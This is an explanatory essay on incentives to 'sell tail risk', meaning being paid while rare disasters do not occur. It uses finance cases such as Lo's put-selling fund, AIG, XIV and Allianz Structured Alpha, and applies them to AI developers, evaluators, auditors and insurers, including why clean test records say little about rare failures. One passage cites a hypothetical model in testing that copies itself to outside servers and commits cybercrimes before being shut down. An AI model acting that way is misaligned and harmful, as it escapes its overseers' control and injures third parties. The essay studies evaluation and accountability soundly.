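# Incentives to Underwrite Rare AI Disasters

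## What does it mean to be paid for disasters that do not happen?

Tail risk is the risk of an improbable but very damaging event. (The "tail" is the thin end of a probability distribution, where the unlikely outcomes lie.) The standard example in finance is a market crash, and in insurance it is a great earthquake. In artificial intelligence, it might be a system that helps someone kill a large number of people, or one that brings down a country's payment network. Some people earn their living from such events not happening. A company that insures houses against earthquakes collects a premium from the owners every year, and in nearly every year it pays almost none of that money back. More broadly, a premium is anything an actor receives for bearing a risk or for vouching that the risk is small, such as a fee, a contract, market share or a good reputation.

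Four kinds of organisation collect premiums of this sort from AI. Developers build the systems, evaluators test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour, auditors check whether a company meets a standard or keeps its own commitments, and insurers cover some of the losses. All four can do well year after year, as long as no very large failure occurs. How much of the loss they would bear largely determines whether they have a reason to prevent such a failure or only to keep collecting until it happens.

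### Selling a put option

A put option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. The seller of the option must buy at that price if the option's buyer chooses to sell. In return, the seller receives a premium at the start and keeps it whatever happens. Someone who owns shares may buy a put for much the same reason a householder buys fire insurance.

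The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin for investors from the US securities regulator, has an example with a share trading at $72, a strike price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 a share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the seller receives $220. If the share ends at $75, nobody wants to sell for $70 what the market will buy for $75. The option expires worthless and the seller keeps the $220. If the share falls to $60, the buyer can make the seller pay $70 for it. The seller then loses $10 a share, less the $2.20 already in hand, which comes to $780 on the contract. In general, where *K* is the strike price, *S* the share price when the buyer exercises the option or lets it expire, and *p* the premium, the seller's profit per share is

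*p* − max(*K* − *S*, 0).

The seller never makes more than *p*, however well the company does, but the loss grows with every dollar that the share falls below the strike price, up to *K* − *p* if the share becomes worthless. *Explaining Put Options (Short and Long)*, a guide from the futures exchange operator CME Group, gives a harsher example in which a trader sells a put with a strike price of 100, the price drops to 20, and the premium offsets only a small part of the 80 lost.

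Share prices often fall by two dollars, so a trader who wants to sell tail risk picks a strike price much further below the market. The buyer will rarely have any use for such an option, so the premium is small and the seller nearly always keeps it. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes the result of selling such puts on the main US share index as positive returns most of the time, with infrequent but extreme losses. Traders call this a short-volatility position. Volatility is the size of the swings in a price, and being "short" something means gaining when there is less of it.

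A position can have this shape without including an option. Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers about such positions, using the example of an investment manager who guarantees other people's debts (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). The manager collects premiums, shows no extra ups and downs, and seems to outperform everyone else. Then a borrower defaults, and the true risk comes to light "too late" for the manager's investors. Funds and banks have lost large sums this way.

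### A 2% chance of losing 100

Suppose a seller collects $1 a year and must pay $100 if a disaster occurs. The chance of the disaster is 2% in any year. The expected payment is 0.02 × $100 = $2 a year, so the seller loses $1 a year on average. A seller who understood this would charge at least $2 a year.

Yet the trade will probably look like a good one for a long time. The chance of one year without a disaster is 98%, and the chance of ten in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Four sellers in five will therefore finish the decade with 10 in takings and a clean record, that is, a history in which the rare loss has not yet occurred. (Such a record is poor evidence that the seller was careful.)

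So far the seller's mistake has been at its own expense. If the seller owns only 10, however, it pays out the 10 when the disaster comes and then closes. Its expected payment drops to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 a year while it still collects 1, so the same mistake now earns it 0.8 a year on average. The disaster is as likely and as large as before, but the remaining 90 falls on other people, at an expected cost to them of 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 a year. The seller and those people together still lose 1 a year on average, as the seller did before.

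Lawyers call such a seller judgment-proof, which means it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award against it, so part of the loss falls on others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that even a large firm is judgment-proof if the catastrophe is big enough, because insolvency limits what anyone pays. Moral hazard, a related term, means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurance creates moral hazard in the people who buy it, and a shortage of assets can have the same effect without any contract.

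A seller who cannot pay for the whole disaster has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, and precautions costing 0.5 a year would cut its chance from 2% to 1%. The precautions would reduce expected losses by 1 a year, so a seller who had to pay the full 100 would buy them. A seller with only 10 at stake would save itself just 0.1 a year, so it would not. This judgment-proof seller can also charge less. At a 2% risk, it needs a premium of 0.2 to break even, while a seller who can pay in full needs 2. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the judgment-proof seller can undercut its sounder rival and take the business.

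### Bearing a loss and vouching against it

A person or organization sells tail risk, in the sense that matters for AI, when it collects a premium either for bearing a rare large loss or for vouching that the loss is unlikely. An insurer bears the loss because it has promised to pay if the disaster happens. A developer also bears it, to the extent that courts would make it pay for the harm. An evaluator that reports no dangerous abilities vouches, because it gives others grounds to believe the loss is unlikely without promising anyone money. An auditor does the same by confirming that a company kept its commitments. Developers also vouch whenever they claim a safety margin, which is the distance between a system's present state and the point at which it would be unacceptably dangerous.

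Those who only vouch have mainly their reputation to lose. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone whose actions may harm others should have to bear some of the damage, and they count lower future earnings as one way of bearing it. Their example is surgeons, whose patients can see malpractice and who must live with the consequences. But they say reputation fails as a stake when the gains are large enough to outweigh a damaged name, or when the harm is so delayed and hard to trace that no one is blamed.

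The argument is general and includes no evidence about AI testing, but it fits the arithmetic above. An evaluator that earns 1 a year in fees and would lose future business worth 10 after a disaster has the same incentives as the seller who owns 10. This can be true even if nobody at the evaluator is dishonest or aware of the incentives. The comparison is unfair to evaluators in one respect, because part of their fee pays for testing that may find a flaw in time, whereas selling a put doesn't make a crash less likely.

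| Actor | How it sells tail risk | What it earns in calm times | What it loses in a disaster | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Vouches | Fees, contracts, standing as an expert | Reputation and later work; damages if a contract or court imposes them | Victims and the public; the developer, as far as it is liable |
| Auditor | Vouches | Fees, repeat business | Reputation and clients; damages if a contract or court imposes them | Victims, and those who relied on the audit |
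| Insurer | Bears | Premiums, and the use of the money until claims fall due | Claims up to the limits of its policies, or up to its capital if that runs out first | The policyholder, then victims |
| Developer | Bears through liability, vouches through safety claims | Sales, investment, market share | Damages, customers and company value, up to all it owns | Victims and the public |

The entries for evaluators and auditors are inferences from the general argument, not from a study of their contracts. More evidence exists about the other two rows, and it complicates both.

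An insurer can avoid a risk altogether by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to do this for AI, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, described a retreat the following month. An insurer that excludes AI disasters and charges nothing for them is not being paid to bear that tail risk. The loss stays with the developer and, once the developer's money runs out, with the victims.

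Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI, found little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof. But he measured this against the largest losses that commercial insurers will cover, and the biggest single policies run to the low billions of dollars. Developers do bear losses of that size. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance had not fully paid for. The filing also warns of losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No company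 has the assets to compensate for those. A developer that can pay for a loss of a few billion dollars can still be judgment-proof for one a thousand times larger, and losses of that larger size define the tail.

### When selling tail risk does harm

Selling tail risk is not inherently wrong. Lo observed that reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, take on this same kind of risk when they cover catastrophes, but they fully know the probabilities and set their reserves accordingly. Their work is useful and earns its premium because it lets a household or business transfer a loss that would ruin it to somebody able to absorb it.

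Insurers do not fully know the chance of a very rare event. Insurance Journal's *Berkshire's 14-Year Insurance Win Streak Comes to an End* (2018) reports an estimate from the investor Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway is a large reinsurer. His experts put the yearly chance of an American catastrophe with insured losses of $400 billion or more at about 2%, though he added that "no one, of course, knows the correct probability". He was more certain about what Berkshire could pay. Its share of a $400 billion loss might be $12 billion, well below what its other businesses earned in a year. At a 2% chance, Berkshire would need some $240 million a year in premiums to cover that share alone. He thought that much of the rest of the industry, and perhaps most of it, would be out of business after such a loss. So two insurers may write the same policy against the same event, and one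 provides a service while the other collects money for a promise it could not keep, more because their reserves differ than because their forecasts do.

The sale does harm, then, when the seller would not bear enough of the loss to price it properly. Three tests help to pick out such cases:

1. The reward comes before the risk resolves.
2. The seller escapes much of the loss.
3. Buyers cannot see the risk.

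Insurers are normally rewarded early, since customers pay at the outset and claims may follow many years later. Buffett gave asbestos as an example in a letter excerpted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Hathaway Chairman Warren Buffett on Insurance Economics and 2004 Results* (2005). Early reward is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem when whoever received it has spent it or moved on before the loss arrives. Trout cites the sociologist John Downer's point that managers stay in their posts for a few years and are judged on quarterly earnings, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for preventing very rare accidents.

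Escaping the loss matters most, because it turned a losing trade into a gain of 0.8 a year. But making people bear their losses does not guarantee prudence. Taleb and Sandis concede that overconfident chief executives with a lot of their own money in their companies sometimes take more risk.

Rajan thought tail risks were the easiest kind for a manager to hide from investors who rely on periodic reports. These reports always show the premiums but rarely the exposure. Taleb and Sandis compare the seller to a builder who cuts corners in the foundations. Even an inspector may miss the flaw, because the builder knows the house better.

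A put sold on an exchange meets only the first test. The seller receives the premium early, but the exchange requires a deposit against losses, and both sides know the terms of the contract. The seller who owned 10 meets the first two tests, and also the third if its customers cannot find out how little it owns.

The third test needs care with AI because the buyer and the victim are often different people. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a developer's customers from those that hurt third parties, and argues that market pressure does much less to encourage developers to prevent the second kind. One of his examples is a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The developer's customers might see that danger and keep buying, since strangers would suffer the harm. Disclosing the risk to buyers does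 little for those strangers unless they, or a court or regulator acting for them, can also see it and do something about it.

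## What happened to investors who sold protection against rare losses?

Hedge funds are private investment pools whose managers may trade almost anything, including options, and rarely explain how. To show how easily such a manager could impress investors, Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners. Its manager only sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which required no skill at choosing shares and no view about the economy. Lo calculated what this would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

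Every month the fund sold puts that expired within three months, at strike prices about 7% below the index. How many it sold depended on its capital, which started at $10 million, and on the deposit that the exchange required. The fund made its first trade on 20 December 1991, when the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 contracts with a strike price of 360 for $4.625 a share, or $1.06 million in total. By 17 January the index had risen to 419 and the same puts cost $1.125 a share, so the fund was up $805,000, or 8%, in four weeks.

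| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The total is a little too high. Lo's worksheet for 1992 lists a $1.87 million profit on that first batch of puts, $805,000 more than the buyers paid for them, but a seller can never make more than the premium. With the error corrected, the return would still be roughly 2,500%.

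The fund's worst stretch came in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It lost nearly a third of its value, while the index lost 14%. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%. An investor who looked only at annual results would have seen eight good years in a row.

The record begins a little over four years after October 1987, when the index fell by about 20% in a single day, and it contains no crash on that scale. A crash of that size would have wiped out the fund. On the first trade, a fall of 19% by the expiry date would have taken the index to 312 and cost the fund everything it had.

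Lo wrote that unscrupulous managers were known to sell puts to build a track record quickly, and that most sophisticated investors could spot this when it was done openly. A second hypothetical fund was harder to detect because it held no options. It bought more of a stock as the price fell and sold as the price rose, which reproduces the gains and losses of selling a put. In one week the stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund's holding rose from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw the full list of several hundred such positions might mistake the manager for a bargain hunter.

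### How selling options flatters the Sharpe ratio

Investors often rank managers by the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe devised in 1966 to compare mutual funds:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − interest on a safe asset) ÷ standard deviation of returns.

The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average, so a high Sharpe ratio means a lot of extra return relative to how much returns vary. But an unusually good year raises the standard deviation just as an unusually bad one does, so it can lower the ratio. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knows which companies will beat the others in their industry. She buys the better half, bets against the worse half, and makes money every year from 1981 to 1999. Her Sharpe ratio is 4.26 across all industries but only about 2.5 in utilities, because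 some of her good years there are much better than others.

A manager without her skill can raise the ratio by selling call options, which trades the highest returns for steady income. A call gives its buyer the right to purchase at a fixed price, so the seller forgoes any gain above that price. Selling puts with exercise prices far below the market brings in more income, but it exposes the seller to large losses that may well not appear in a short record.

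In one worked example, shares have an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, safe assets pay 5%, and holding the shares alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. If, for each share held, a manager also sells 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the market price and 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above it, the ratio rises to 0.743 without any skill on the manager's part. But once the shares fall below the lower strike price, the portfolio loses $3.58 for every further dollar they fall.

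Goetzmann and colleagues thought that something like this had happened to the Art Institute of Chicago, which lost nearly $43 million in a Dallas hedge fund. The fund's founder had boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry, and he seems to have raised that ratio partly by selling puts. He told museum officials that the fund could lose money only if the shares underlying its options fell by more than 30%.

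This kind of manipulation cannot fully explain Capital Decimation's record. The worked example uses annual returns, while Lo used monthly ones. When Goetzmann and colleagues used monthly returns, even the best mixture of fairly priced options raised the ratio by less than 3% in the cases they calculated. Lo's fund had about twice the index's ratio. Either buyers in the 1990s paid well above fair value for puts or the fund was lucky to miss a crash, and probably both.

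### What hedge fund investors should have asked for

Real hedge funds, as a group, behaved rather like a less risky version of Lo's invented fund, Capital Decimation. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) tried to reproduce the returns of a broad hedge fund index from 1996 to 2010 using only cash and puts on the S&P 500. They tested strike prices that averaged between 4% and 13% below the market, and for each they sold enough puts per dollar of capital to match the index's average return before fees. Their preferred version used less than a third of Capital Decimation's leverage.

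The averages matched by design, so the test was whether the gains and losses came at the same times, and on the whole they did. Both the hedge funds and the put sellers lost heavily in August 1998 and in the autumn of 2008, were roughly flat after the internet bubble burst, and did well in booms. Jurek and Stafford then chose puts using only data up to June 2003 and tested the match over the following seven and a half years. It held for funds that deal mainly in shares, but was poor for those that bet on currencies, commodities and interest rates.

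This suggests that someone holding a broad mix of hedge funds had much the same experience as someone selling puts, but it does not show that the funds were selling puts. When Jurek and Stafford ran a regression that already included the usual measures of market exposure, adding put selling did not reliably help explain the funds' returns. They argued that regression is a poor tool here because hedge funds often report smoothed returns.

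The capital asset pricing model, the usual way to estimate the return an investor should demand, bases that return on how closely an investment moves with the market as a whole. Hedge funds moved with the market only loosely on average, so the model implied that about 3% a year above the safe interest rate was enough. But that average combines many calm months, when the link hardly mattered, with a few terrible ones, when hedge funds and shares fell together. Those months would badly hurt an endowment with 35% to 50% of its money in hedge funds. Jurek and Stafford estimate that such an endowment should have required a return of 6.9% to 8.7% above the safe rate.

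Investors earned a little over 6% after fees. They beat the market by at least three percentage points a year on the usual benchmark, but fell short by 0.6 to 2.5 points on Jurek and Stafford's, a gap that could be due to chance. Even this probably overstates the funds' performance, since hedge fund indices tend to leave out funds that failed. Selling the puts directly would have earned 3.5 to 4 points a year more than the funds' investors received, largely because it would have avoided the hedge fund manager's fees.

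### Does selling volatility still pay?

All these results depend on how much buyers overpay for options. The volatility risk premium measures this as the gap between the market swings that option prices imply and those that then occur. When the implied swings are larger, option sellers profit on average.

Investors who sold protection against stock market falls profited for a long time. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) found that puts on the S&P 500 used to cost buyers far more than the market's movements could explain, especially between 1987 and 2005. They found no such excess cost after about 2010. After adjusting for market movements, someone who kept buying puts 5% below the market from March 2009 to the end of 2022 would have broken even, and so would the seller. A June 2026 revision, summarised in Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still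 the Same Risk Premium?* (2026), extends the data to 2025 and dates the change to around 2012.

Their explanation is that dealers used to end up holding most of the crash risk that other investors wanted to shed, and charged extra for carrying so much of it. Since then, ordinary investors have found it easier to sell options themselves, and dealers' hedging costs have fallen. Dew-Becker and Giglio support this with imitation puts, which they built by trading the share index daily in data going back to 1926. These gave good protection in every crash of the period and never cost an unusual amount. The average shareholder seems never to have demanded much extra return for bearing crash risk. The extra that option buyers paid went to a few dealers who could not easily pass the risk on.

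*The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) reports a more favorable figure: people who sold variance (the square of volatility) from July 1998 to November 2025 kept 34% of what they charged for it. But that average includes the lucrative years before 2012, and a quarter of the months produced 64% of the total. It also isn't adjusted for ordinary exposure to the market, so it doesn't conflict with Dew-Becker and Giglio. In *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, the investment firm Capstone put the average short-term premium on the S&P 500 at zero since the Covid turmoil.

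Investors have kept selling anyway. According to Premialab's *The Options Experts who Think Vol Selling is a Broken Trade*, assets in exchange-traded funds that sell share volatility have grown from $15 billion to more than $80 billion since early 2022. If the premium has gone, these investors still bear the risk of a crash but no longer earn anything extra for it.

### AIG's credit default swaps

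Credit default swaps, which were not legally insurance, did the most to bring down American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, in 2008. The seller of a swap receives regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults. AIG's financial products unit sold swaps on pools of mortgage debt and collected payments while homeowners kept paying their mortgages. At one point it had $79 billion of these swaps outstanding, according to ProgramBusiness' *FCIC*, a trade-press account of the official inquiry into the crisis.

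AIG thought the risk was tiny because it had covered the slices of each pool that would lose money last, which were rated triple-A or considered even safer. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG and others had trusted models in which successful loans in one region would offset defaults in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted across the country at once.

Lo had described the statistical trap seven years earlier, with hedge funds in mind. Suppose two investments normally move independently, but with probability *p* a shared catastrophe strikes both, and the variance it causes is ten times that of their ordinary movements. Their correlation over all periods is then

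*p* / (*p* + 0.1).

If *p* is 0.001, the correlation is less than 1%, and anyone who examines data from ordinary years will conclude that the two are unrelated. When the catastrophe comes, the correlation is 1/1.1, or about 91%.

AIG suffered losses before most of the defaults happened. Its contracts required it to post collateral as the mortgage pools lost market value, and a cut in its credit rating would have triggered further demands. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that in August 2008 Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, listed these calls for cash alongside heavy losses from securities lending. Even if AIG was right about many of the mortgages in the long run, it could still have run out of money that September.

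The buyers of protection lost very little. AIG's swap counterparties were paid $62.1 billion during the rescue (House Oversight Committee, *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort*, 2010). The inspector general for the bailout testified that they received effectively the full face value of their contracts (House Oversight Committee, 2012). The whole rescue came to $182 billion (Luhby, *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*, 2010). AIG's shareholders lost most of their investment. The government eventually recovered more than it put in, but taxpayers had carried the risk of a much worse outcome without being paid a premium for it.

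Insurance regulators might have prevented this by making AIG hold reserves against the swaps. But Congress had deregulated such contracts, and state regulators had no authority over them even though they resembled insurance, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the Commission's findings.

### The inverse-volatility products of February 2018

AIG sold its protection to banks. By the 2010s, anyone with a brokerage account could take the same side of a similar trade through exchange-traded products, which the investment writer Larry Swedroe notes are one way to bet against volatility. The best known was XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse. It aimed to gain each day whatever percentage futures on the VIX lost. The VIX is an index of the swings that option prices imply for the coming month. Markets were exceptionally calm in 2017, and XIV nearly tripled.

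A product like this loses everything if the futures double in a day. It also has to buy futures as their price rises. Suppose it has $100 of assets and a $100 bet against the futures, which then rise 10%. It now has $90 of assets and a $110 bet, so it must buy back $20 of futures before the close to bring the bet down to $90. When several large products do this together, their buying pushes the price up further and adds to their losses.

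On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, which was a large drop but not a crash. The VIX rose from 17 to 37. XIV, which had held nearly $2 billion, lost more than 90% of its value, and Credit Suisse closed it later that month. The note's documents had warned of such a loss, and its holders bore it themselves. They could lose no more than they had invested, so unlike AIG, they had no obligations they couldn't meet.

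### Allianz's Structured Alpha funds

Structured Alpha was a group of 17 funds run by an American arm of the German insurer Allianz. The funds traded options to try to beat an index whichever way it moved. At their height, the funds held over $11 billion, and their investors included pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, universities and religious organisations.

According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* from the criminal case, these investors thought they were buying funds that owned protection against a sudden crash. Marketing material described hedges with strike prices 10% to 25% below the market. From late 2015 the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, had the funds buy cheaper hedges with lower strike prices, which by February 2018 averaged between 30% and 50% below the market. A put with a strike price 45% below the market pays nothing at expiry unless the market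 falls by more than 45%.

Tournant and a colleague doctored more than 75 risk reports for investors who had asked for evidence. The original reports came from an affiliate whose staff had no stake in the funds' performance. The SEC (2022) found that in one report, someone had changed a projected crash loss from 42% to 4% by deleting the digit 2.

Getting away with this did not take much cunning. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*, Tournant told investors that Allianz watched over him like a "master cop", but no one at the company was responsible for checking that the hedges matched the promise. Internal auditors found errors in the marketing material in 2017, but the company gave the follow-up to product specialists whose pay rose with the funds' results.

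The funds charged no fixed fee but took 30% of each quarter's gains above the index. Investors paid over $550 million in fees, and in 2019 Tournant and his co-manager, Trevor Taylor, received $13 million each. The funds lost more than $7 billion in value in the Covid crash of March 2020, including $3.2 billion of the money investors had originally put in, and then shut down.

Allianz and its American arm agreed to pay investors over $5 billion, and the arm also accepted a criminal fine of about $2.3 billion. The managers paid far less. According to the SEC (2025), Tournant forfeited $17.6 million and served his sentence at home and on probation, while Taylor got probation and forfeited $13.5 million, roughly what he had earned in 2019 alone. The investors recovered so much because the managers had a very rich employer. A small independent fund with the same positions could have repaid little.

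### Honest sellers of rare losses

Selling protection against rare losses can still be a legitimate trade. Swedroe explains that the price of passing on a risk covers the seller's expected payout plus something extra for uncertain and possibly abrupt losses. If there is a 2% chance each year of losing 100, a seller who charges 3 a year keeps 1 a year on average.

Catastrophe reinsurance, Lo's own example of a sound business in tail risk, works on this principle. It also has an advantage over selling index puts, where a market crash causes losses on every contract at once. An earthquake in California does not make a hurricane in Florida more likely, so a reinsurer can cover both and expect to pay for only one at a time. AIG believed that the risks in its mortgage pools were independent in the same way.

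The fall in the volatility premium also helps buyers, because sellers now charge less for protection against crashes. Dew-Becker and Giglio regard the change as a sign that markets have become more efficient.

Some ordinary strategies produce a put seller's pattern of returns without using options, so the pattern doesn't prove that a manager meant to deceive anyone. In merger arbitrage, a fund buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover, at slightly less than the agreed price, and collects the difference when the deal goes through. Most deals go through, but more fail when the stock market drops. Jurek and Stafford describe lending to companies and buying distressed firms similarly, since both do well until the economy gets bad enough. Borrowed money makes the pattern stronger, because lenders and investors become more demanding just after a loss. Goetzmann and colleagues point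 out that even the shares of small companies behave a little as if their owners had sold puts.

The false paperwork made Structured Alpha a crime. Investigators could compare the altered risk reports with the originals, and the promised hedges with the ones the funds held. The returns alone would not have shown whether there was fraud, because a manager who had honestly misjudged the risk could have produced much the same returns before March 2020.

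## Why can a clean record not separate careful from careless risk-takers?

Structured Alpha's investors could see its returns but not its hedges, so they judged the managers by a record that did not yet include a crash like the one in March 2020. Patients judge surgeons by similar records. In the 1990s, surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations were reporting series with no deaths, and some with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that such a series does not mean the risk is zero. After *n* operations without a disaster, the true risk per operation could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

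The rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose each operation has a probability *p* of going badly wrong. The chance that none of *n* operations does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can be fairly confident that the risk is below 3%, but the record alone gives no good reason to think it is below 1%. The approximation works well when *n* is above 30. For ten clean years the exact bound is 26% a year, which would not much reassure the customers of a seller with a clean decade. The rule also requires independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. One outcome must have no bearing on the next.

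Estimating a small risk takes even more data than putting a ceiling on it. Lo imagined someone who counts how often a rare event happens over *T* years and divides by *T*. The standard error of that estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). If the true probability is 5% a year and the standard error has to be one percentage point, then

*T* = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years.

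Even after 475 years of data, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%. Rarer events require even more data. Estimating a 2% risk with the same relative precision (a standard error of 0.4 percentage points) would take 1,225 years.

AI testers can put hundreds of requests to a model in an afternoon instead of waiting years for a record to build up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that if a model gives only harmless answers to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 hostile requests, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or one in 174. Tests of this size are useful for common failures. With 299 prompts, a tester has less than a 5% chance of passing a model that does harm 1% of the time. The tester would need almost 30,000 prompts to have the same assurance about a model that does harm once in 10,000 requests, and the largest of the eight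 test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), testers usually send a model hundreds to thousands of queries, while users send billions a day once it is deployed. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would almost never appear in such a test, but it would occur about a thousand times in every billion requests.

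### Two evaluators, one careful

Suppose one evaluator is careful, and each model it clears has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Another is careless, perhaps approving everything it receives, and each model it clears has a 5% chance. After 20 clearances, the careful evaluator has an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99²⁰) and the careless one has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). If a client picks one without knowing which is which and then learns that it has a clean record, the odds that it is the careful one are 82 to 36, or about 2.3 to 1, so there is still a 30% chance that the client picked the careless one.

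| Clearances | Careful evaluator still clean | Careless evaluator still clean | Odds that a clean record belongs to the careful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 7.9 to 1 |
| 73 | 48% | 2% | 20 to 1 |

Each clean clearance multiplies the odds that the evaluator is careful by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Reaching 20 to 1, a common standard of strong evidence, takes ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 73 clearances. By then, even a careful evaluator is slightly more likely than not to have cleared a model that caused a disaster, so it probably won't have the clean record it needs. A 1% chance of disaster per model is also high. If the two evaluators' risks were 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000, the client would need about 7,500 clean clearances.

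The client would learn much more from one disaster. It is five times as likely under the careless evaluator, so it moves the odds as far one way as 39 clean clearances move them the other. The size of this imbalance depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur compared a clean record on 520 prompts with a single harmful answer, as evidence of whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate. When the rate is above about 0.13%, the clean record is the stronger evidence, because several failures should have turned up by then. At one in 10,000, the single failure is about 26 times stronger. A clean record is therefore nearly useless for judging the rare failures that make up tail risk, though it is quite informative about frequent ones.

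### The hedge fund manager who cannot fail to look good

A careless evaluator has a clean record by luck, but a fund manager can make such luck likely in advance. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) explains how, using the example of a manager called Oz. He starts a fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year. He charges the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of assets each year plus 20% of any gain above the benchmark.

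At the start of the year Oz sells bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet pays its buyer $1 million if the event occurs, so its fair price is $100,000. His original $100 million plus the proceeds of the sales can cover 111 bets. He puts all the money in Treasury bills that yield 4%. Nine times in ten the event does not occur, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If the event occurs, he pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with $4.5 million. On average the fund earns about what Treasury bills pay, before Oz takes his fees.

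If the fund survives, Oz does the same the next year with more money. His expected fees over five years exceed $19 million, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the fund closes on schedule without a crash and nobody finds out. If it crashes, he can start another fund under a new name.

Foster and Young proved that this works for any target. Let *x*₁ be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in the first year, so that 1.03 means 3% more than the benchmark, and so on up to year *T*. A manager with no skill can reproduce any such series of excess returns with probability

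1/(*x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*ₜ), where the last factor is the one for year *T*.

The proof uses the same idea as Oz's trick. A manager who has *w* dollars and wants to multiply them by *x* sells bets on a single event, each paying $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*. At a fair price, each bet brings in 1 − 1/*x* dollars. The manager can cover *c* bets if *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*) = *c*, which gives *c* = *xw*. With probability 1/*x* nobody collects, and the manager has *xw* dollars. Otherwise the buyers take everything. (A manager who keeps the money in the benchmark asset also earns the benchmark's return.) If the manager repeats this every year, the chance of surviving several years is the product of the yearly chances. Oz aimed for a factor of about 1.11, so his chance of surviving each year was 1/1.11, or about 90%.

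A manager who fakes a smaller excess return is likely to go longer without being exposed. One who pretends to beat the benchmark by 3% a year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting twenty. At 10% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 39%. Daily reporting would not help, because the daily chances of avoiding exposure multiply to the same chance over the whole period.

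The theorem also shows that under any contract that never makes the manager pay for bad results, the fake's expected fees, relative to the fund's expected return, are at least as large as those of a skilled manager who delivers the same series of returns with certainty. Penalties and clawbacks reduce the problem but don't remove it. The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone.

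The manager need not be dishonest. Foster and Young distinguish the con artist, who knows he has no skill, from the unskilled manager who sincerely thinks he has some. The fee structure rewards both for the same strategies, and their investors do equally badly.

### What carries over to evaluators

The theorem does not apply to evaluators because they don't trade options. Oz can choose exactly how likely his crash is because he can sell a bet on almost any event at close to its fair price. An evaluator has no such market. It must accept whatever risk remains in the models it clears, and it cannot make its performance look better by taking on more risk.

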